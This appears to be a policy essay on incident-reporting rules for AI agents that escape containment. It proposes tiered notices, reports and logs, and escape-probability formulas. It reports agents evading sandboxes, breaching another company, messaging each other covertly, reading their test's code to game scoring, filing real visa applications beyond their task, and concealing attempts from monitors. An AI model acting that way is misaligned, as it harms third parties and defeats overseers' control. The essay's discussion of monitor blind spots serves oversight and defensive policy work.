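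This partly answers the most common objection to low thresholds, that reports would swamp whoever has to read them. The worry is reasonable, since Johnson (2026) reports in *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* that many of the AI companies' own researchers think hundreds or even thousands of sandbox escapes may have happened in the summer of 2026. Two thousand written reports at $50,000 each would cost $100 million, but 2,000 log entries at $250 each would cost $500,000. A well-designed form also helps. The US cybersecurity agency CISA changed its incident form in November 2026 partly so that analysts could decide which reports to read first, according to Pogorelec (2026) in *CISA tweaks cyber incident form to spot attacks that might be linked*.

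The value of *r* depends on who receives the report and what they do with it. Healey (2026), in *Why Report Cyber Incidents Anyway?*, argues that policymakers should tie reporting rules to the public purposes they serve, and the formula shows why. If the recipient files reports without acting on them, *r* might be 0.01% instead of 1%. With a loss of $1 billion, the threshold for a written report then rises from 0.5% to 50%, which almost no incident would meet.

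Weak regulators are therefore a real objection to a low threshold, and they are common. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) assessed 24 countries and found that fewer than 30% had relatively stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses. But the objection weakens as the possible loss grows. If the loss would be $100 billion, the threshold returns to 0.5% even when the regulator receiving the reports removes only 0.01% of the risk. Hiring a few people competent to read the reports would also usually cost less than accepting the risk.

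The least reliable input is *p*, because nobody has failure rates for AI like the decades of data that nuclear analysts can draw on. As with the reactor barriers, an event that leaves three good safeguards in place can have a *p* of one in a million or about one in ten, depending on how likely one cause is to defeat all three. The thresholds for a written report lie between these figures, so a developer could justify reporting or staying silent by choosing an assumption that nobody can check. A developer that has to estimate *p* before it knows whether to report also has a reason to estimate low.

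A regulator can still justify requiring reports without knowing *p*, however. If it thinks *p* is equally likely to be one in 100,000 or one in 100, it should use the average, which is just above one in 200 and so just high enough to justify a written report even with the smaller loss. When estimates differ by orders of magnitude, the high ones largely determine the average.

It seems best, then, for legislators to use the formula once, to decide which barriers matter, and to write those barriers into the law. An engineer on call can tell whether an agent has reached the internet from a machine that was supposed to be cut off from it, but can't estimate the probability of a catastrophe.

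### Proposals for AI reporting

The think tank GovAI's seven recommendations, published in September 2026 in *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, would extend mandatory reporting to near misses and to incidents during training, evaluation and internal use. Developers would have to preserve specified data and be able to attribute agents' actions more reliably. That would address a problem in the July breach, when OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a worried customer without knowing that its own agents were the intruders. GovAI also wants independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses, and a trial of legal protection for early and candid reports. Finally, it recommends plans to fix failures, with checks that the fixes are made and that other companies learn of them.

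METR, the nonprofit that later helped investigate the July breach, made a related proposal soon after OpenAI disclosed its role. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* describes a system in which companies would log all such incidents and investigate the worst ones in depth, with independent researchers leading or at least reviewing the investigations. The researchers would need to run the models involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for earlier examples of the same behaviour. They might also retrain a model without part of its data to see whether the behaviour disappears. METR accepts that this could take weeks or months and suggests narrower inquiries to establish the basic facts sooner.

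METR's staff got much less in August. Wijk and colleagues had six days on OpenAI's premises and could not run the main model. Johnson reports a different complaint from critics, who think OpenAI and Anthropic rely too heavily on a few little-known groups such as METR and Redwood Research, and ask why the companies don't use established firms that specialise in responding to cyberattacks. METR does have an interest in recommending work that it is well placed to do. But an established firm would also need access to the model and the training data to find out why the agents behaved as they did.

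In October, the White House's new task force, the Super Intelligence Force, said developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models, according to *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026). The task force then put Emil Michael, an under secretary at the Department of War, in charge of designing a process for these disclosures. The next day, three federal agencies published ten practices for companies to follow.

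NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) defines a control incident as one in which agents take "significant uninstructed actions" that compromise the limits, controls or security measures their operator has set. ("Super intelligence" is the administration's term for advanced AI.) The definition applies whether or not anyone outside the company is affected, and whether the agent was in development, under evaluation or in use. A control near miss is an event that created a foreseeable or imminent risk of such an incident. These definitions are much closer to precursor-based reporting than anything in the state laws.

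They have two weaknesses as triggers. "Significant" lets the company decide what counts, and "uninstructed" excludes an agent that an attacker has hijacked, for example by planting instructions on a web page. That exclusion makes sense for research into why agents misbehave, but a developer that finds an agent outside its sandbox may need days to learn whether somebody sent it there, and the first notice shouldn't have to wait until then.

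The practices are also voluntary. Google decided that its model's three intrusions in May did not warrant disclosure, and another company could decide the same about its own incidents. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) still lists information sharing and the division of responsibilities between developers, deployers and users as future work.

All these proposals focus on companies that build or test advanced agents. In *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, written for Cornell University's Citizens and Technology Lab, Matias and Zhang (2026) argue that this is too narrow. New York's and California's laws identify the developers they cover largely by the computing power used to train their models. Matias and Zhang would look instead at how autonomously a system acts, where people deploy it and what tools it can use. They cite University of Toronto research from June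 2026 showing that freely available models running on local machines could power a computer worm that changes its strategy as it spreads. The developer of an open-weight model, which anyone can download, cannot see what the model does on other people's computers, so Matias and Zhang want reporting duties to extend along the whole supply chain.

The gap is real, though it's hard to fill completely. Meta's agent system Muse reached more than four million users within weeks, which is too many to require a monthly log from each. A duty tied to barriers can at least apply to whoever runs the agent, whether or not that company trained the model. Regulators could reasonably require urgent notices from any business that runs agents with access to important systems, and detailed logs only from the largest developers.

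### An example with three tiers

The rule below combines these ideas. Its tiers differ in how much they burden the developer and in how many barriers are likely to remain when each tier applies.

| Tier | Deadline | What triggers it |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | 24 hours | An agent breaks into a system outside the company. An attempt to stop an agent fails. An agent alters logs or monitoring that staff rely on. A model's weights leave the machines meant to hold them. |
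| Report | 72 hours | An agent reaches a network it was cut off from. An agent gains rights over a shared service that nobody gave it. An agent acts on outside people or live systems that its task excluded. |
| Log | Monthly, by the 10th | An agent tries any of these things and a barrier stops it. Agents meant to work separately exchange messages. |

The rule covers training, testing and internal use as well as released products. It exempts behaviour that a test was designed to provoke, provided the behaviour stays inside the test. For example, a company need not report an agent that hacks a practice target during a hacking exercise unless the agent leaves the exercise. Companies can therefore keep running dangerous tests without creating legal duties, as long as the tests remain contained.

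Events with the same apparent root cause go into one report, which the developer updates, so that a single misconfigured server doesn't produce a thousand reports. A case moves up a tier if one cause lets agents past two different barriers, or if the event recurs after the developer has reported a fix. Financial regulators already add up small failures with a shared cause. Doing the same for AI makes sense because when two barriers fail together, there is more reason to doubt that the next one will hold.

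A monthly log is more work than the quarterly summaries that California requires for risks from internal use, but quarterly reporting would be too slow. About nine weeks passed between the first failed attempt by OpenAI's agents to get online and their attack on Hugging Face. A quarterly log covering April to June would have reached the regulator in July, when the breach was under way or over.

The reporting period starts when anyone working for the developer, including a contractor, learns the facts that meet a trigger, even if the developer hasn't yet determined the event's cause or severity. This avoids the main problem with California's deception category, under which a company must finish much of its investigation before it knows whether to report.

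If the reporting deadline starts when a company learns of an incident, the company can avoid reporting by not looking for incidents. Matias and Zhang think that New York's law already gives some companies an incentive to avoid reporting. Late detection also accounts for much of the existing delay. According to *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents* (Bouke, 2026), an OpenAI agent entered the Australian Medicare portal on 18 June, OpenAI detected this 54 days later, and the public heard 44 days after that. In July, one of Anthropic's models sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police. Hoefer reports that the company detected it only in late September and told the police in early October. The police complained about a two-month delay, which a 72-hour deadline running from detection would have shortened by a few days at most.

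The rule therefore needs to require developers to look for incidents. It could require them to keep their agents' activity records for a year, search a fixed share of those records each month and state in the log how much they searched. Anthropic's experience suggests that this is feasible, as it found three intrusions within a day of starting to look, though it missed a fourth. Outsiders should be able to report too. The federal practices ask companies to set up channels for affected third parties to contact them, and an independent channel to the regulator would be even better. *Deviant Machines* (2026) notes that a dataset from the research group Transluce moved the earliest known activity by such agents from May 2026 back to March, and possibly to November 2025, two months before any incident that developers had disclosed.

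### The tiers applied to May to July 2026

| Event | When staff knew | Tier | Due |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failed attempt to get online, 8 May | Apparently not at the time | Log | 10 June, if a search found it |
| Notes between agents, from 12 May | About 26 May | Log | 10 June |
| Internet access through the package service, 26 May | About 26 May | Report, raised to notice | 27 May |
| Administrator rights over the package service, from 26 June | 27 June | Report, raised to notice | 28 June |
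| New route online after the restart, 8 July | Apparently not until 20 July | Notice | Too late to matter |
| Hugging Face breach, 11–13 July | 20 July | Notice | 21 July |

The internet access of 26 May would normally call for a report within 72 hours. It moves up a tier because agents had used the same package service to get past two barriers, the separation between agents and the block on internet access. The takeover in June moves up for the same reason. The rule's only benefit would have been notice of these two events, 45 days and 13 days before the attack on Hugging Face began. Neither the internet access nor the takeover clearly met California's definition. The rule would have added nothing for the breach itself, because OpenAI disclosed its role on 21 July anyway.

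Even the smallest event in the table, the episode of 8 May, is hard to classify. Bouke reads it as a blocked attempt on one route and a partial escape on another, because the agent managed to write something to the package service that OpenAI had not intended. A log can record both descriptions without anyone deciding which is right.

It is easy to write a rule that catches known events, so testing the tiers on other cases is fairer. Hoefer describes a case in which an Anthropic model was meant to fill in a practice copy of a US government form. When the practice copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and filed 20 incomplete visa applications across May and August. The model did not hack anything, and the department processed none of the applications. The tiers require a single report within 72 hours of detection, because the model acted on a live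 system that its task excluded.

Google's three intrusions would have required a notice in July, when the company learned of them, about two months before the press revealed them. *Fixed or just hidden?* (Hochberg, 2026) mentions that on 20 September an OpenAI agent in training got round its sandbox's network restrictions and contacted an outside service, and that OpenAI then paused the training of its most capable models. The breach would have required a report within 72 hours. OpenAI had let a run continue after a worse event in June, so it seems to have lowered its threshold for pausing training.

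The tiers work less well when nobody can tell what the operator intended. A business that gives an agent broad access to the web and a vague goal has set few barriers for it to defeat, so almost nothing the agent does will trigger a report unless it breaks into something. An operator could evade the rule by setting no barriers at all. To prevent that, regulators would have to set minimum barriers for the riskiest uses, which is a larger job than writing a reporting rule.

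### Whether a report would have changed anything

A notice on 27 May would probably not have prevented the breach. OpenAI had the same information and did not act on it. A regulator reading a short message about agents using a package service to get online would have had even less reason to expect an attack on another company.

The notice of 28 June had a better chance of prompting intervention. By then agents held administrator rights during a test of hacking ability, and on-call staff had advised that the run could continue. A competent official might have asked who had approved that decision and whether they knew about the message board. The most useful time to intervene would have been the restart of 7 July, after which agents were back on the internet within about a day. One of the federal practices is to verify and strengthen containment before agents resume work, and Johnson notes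 that, under the guidance, senior executives should take part in restart decisions once they know the risks. A regulator that had asked in early July for evidence of these steps could have delayed the restart.

The regulator would have needed people who could understand the report within days and the authority to insist on an answer, which is a lot to ask of existing institutions. Hochberg doubts that any present institution has the legal authority and access needed to collect reports from every developer. OpenAI might also have answered, truthfully, that it had fixed the known weaknesses, but the agents then used a different flaw. On balance, a notice in June would have made the breach only somewhat less likely.

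Reports can also help even if no regulator acts on them. To fill in the form, somebody at OpenAI would have had to collect facts that were scattered among several teams in May and June, including how the agents communicated and what rights they held. A mandatory question about communication between agents might have alerted the leaders who handled the July outage to the message board.

The best evidence that reports are useful is that OpenAI's disclosure on 21 July prompted Anthropic to search its records and find its own intrusions. If a warning about OpenAI's agents had gone to other developers on 27 May, Anthropic might have begun that search eight weeks earlier. A confidential note about a package service would have caused less alarm than a public scandal, so the effect might have been smaller. But this part of *r* doesn't depend on a regulator's ability to judge an event, only on its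 willingness to pass the news on, which everyone failed to do at Three Mile Island.

### What a report has to record

Estimating *p* from reports requires knowing about the escape attempts that failed. Bouke adapts a model from survival analysis for this. An agent makes repeated attempts at a task until it finishes within its limits, stops safely (by giving up or asking for help), or escapes those limits. If a barrier blocks an escape attempt, the attempt is recorded and the run continues.

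The chance of an escape on any one attempt is

*e* = *a* × *b*

where *a* is the chance that the agent tries something outside its limits and *b* is the chance that the barrier lets it through. Bouke cites an evaluation in which a model attempted a prohibited action in 23 of 25 runs and succeeded in 3. Treating each run as one attempt, *a* is 92%, *b* is 13% and *e* is 12%. Now imagine a second model that tries in only 3 runs of 25 and meets no barrier at all. It also escapes 12% of the time. A regulator who heard only about escapes would think the two cases equally bad, yet the first calls for retraining the model and the second for building a barrier. The first model is also far more dangerous if anyone moves it to a less secure setting.

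Exposure matters as much as the number of attempts. If *h* is the total chance that an attempt ends the run in any of the three ways, and the chances stay constant, then the probability of an escape within *K* attempts is

(*e*/*h*) × [1 − (1 − *h*)^*K*]

Suppose an agent has a 0.1% chance of escaping on each attempt at a task. If the task is solvable, the agent also has a 1% chance per attempt of finishing or stopping. If the task is impossible, it can't finish and has only a 0.1% chance per attempt of stopping.

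| Attempts allowed | Chance of escape, solvable task | Chance of escape, impossible task |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| 100 | 6.1% | 9.1% |
| 1,000 | 9.1% | 43% |

In this invented example, a short test can't distinguish the two tasks, but a long run on the impossible one is almost five times as dangerous as the same run on the solvable one. OpenAI blamed the July breach on impossible tasks and persistence over long runs. A report that omits how long the agents ran and whether they could have succeeded honestly leaves out two of the facts that matter most for predicting the next escape. The number of agents matters too. If each of 1,200 agents has a 0.1% chance of escaping and they act independently, the chance that at least one escapes is 1 − 0.999^1200, or about 70%. Agents that share what they learn aren't independent, so the true figure could be quite different.

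Current reports fall short of this standard. Bouke examined 22 of them, and none gives the number of attempts before an escape or the number that barriers blocked. Nine leave unclear whether the agent could have completed its task within its limits, and five omit whether it tried to stop, which can seriously mislead readers. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 tried to abort its task with a command that failed because of a misconfiguration, then tried to give up seven more times. Anyone who read only that it kept going would blame the model for a fault in its environment.

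The audit relies largely on one person's reading of the reports. When a second reader judged whether each task had been feasible, the two agreed on only 55% of the reports, mostly because one inferred an answer where the other recorded "unknown". The reports needed a field for feasibility, because readers couldn't reliably tell it from what was written.

For each incident, Bouke would require:

- whether the agent could have completed the task within its limits
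- whether it had a way to stop or ask for help, and whether it tried to use it
- what let it through, such as an open internet connection or an exposed password
- how many agents took part and how they communicated
- when the event happened, when the developer detected it and when it was disclosed

The monthly log should give the number of runs, how many attempts each run allowed, how often agents tried to get past each barrier, and how often the barrier held. *Deviant Machines* likewise calls for a count of contained cases as well as failures. A regulator could then see that attempts on the network boundary had doubled while escapes remained rare, an early warning that a list of escapes would not give.

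These figures depend on how many attempts the monitoring catches. Bouke points out that if agents conceal some of their attempts, estimates of both *a* and *e* will be too low. METR's president, Chris Painter, told Congress in October that developers rely almost entirely on other AI systems to watch their models, because there is too much data for people to read. Staff can partly correct for missed attempts by planting known breakout attempts in the records and reporting how many the monitor catches. If it catches 80 of 100, then 400 detected attempts suggest that about 500 took place. The true number is probably higher, because attempts written by staff are likely to be easier to spot than those an agent has tried to hide.

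Reports should also cover repairs. Hochberg wants them to state what the developer changed, whether the change penalised the bad behaviour or removed its cause, and whether an independent monitor later confirmed that the behaviour had stopped. Penalising a model whenever a monitor catches it may teach it to avoid the monitor. Without independent confirmation, a regulator might mistake a fall in recorded attempts for a success.

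### Secrets and self-incrimination

A detailed report could help an attacker or a future model. During the July breach, agents read the published paper and code behind their test to work out how it would score them. Hochberg therefore recommends leaving out details that could help a model evade monitors, and cites software companies' practice of telling the affected vendor about a flaw privately and the public only once a fix exists.

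Much of the most sensitive material need not go into a report. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) separates what a report should include from what developers should keep and show to investigators on request. It recommends that investigators have the agent's activity logs, documentation of the system and access to it, and information about the tools the agent used. Under the three tiers, a notice could be a few lines on which barrier failed, when, and whether the agent is still running. The developer would keep the transcripts and be required to preserve them. This also suggests how much to require at each stage of reporting, which Sidhu and colleagues list as an open question.

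Lawyers will worry more about the company's own legal exposure. As Hoefer observes, a candid report sets out what failed, when the company found out and what its engineers knew. That information is as useful to a plaintiff or prosecutor as to a safety regulator, and a company that fears this will report late and vaguely. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, a 2024 paper from the think tank IAPS, proposes that regulation protect companies from liability that arises from taking part in a reporting scheme. For voluntary schemes, it also suggests that developers pay a deposit and get it back in stages as they report in good faith.

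If such protection covered the incident as well as the report, Hugging Face could lose the right to claim for damage done by OpenAI's agents just because OpenAI had filed a report. A narrower version would bar courts and regulators from using a timely report as evidence against the company that made it, but they could still establish the same facts from other records. Companies would still face penalties for concealing an incident or reporting it late. The American aviation regulator already offers similar protection to pilots who report honest mistakes.

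Protection would do the most good in the lowest tier. A company that has broken into somebody else's servers will face questions whatever it reports, and the victim may already have called the police. But when an attempt is blocked, usually nobody outside the company knows about it and nobody has suffered a loss. Protecting the monthly log from use in court would therefore have almost no effect on injured people's claims, and it would remove a reason for companies to avoid counting blocked attempts.
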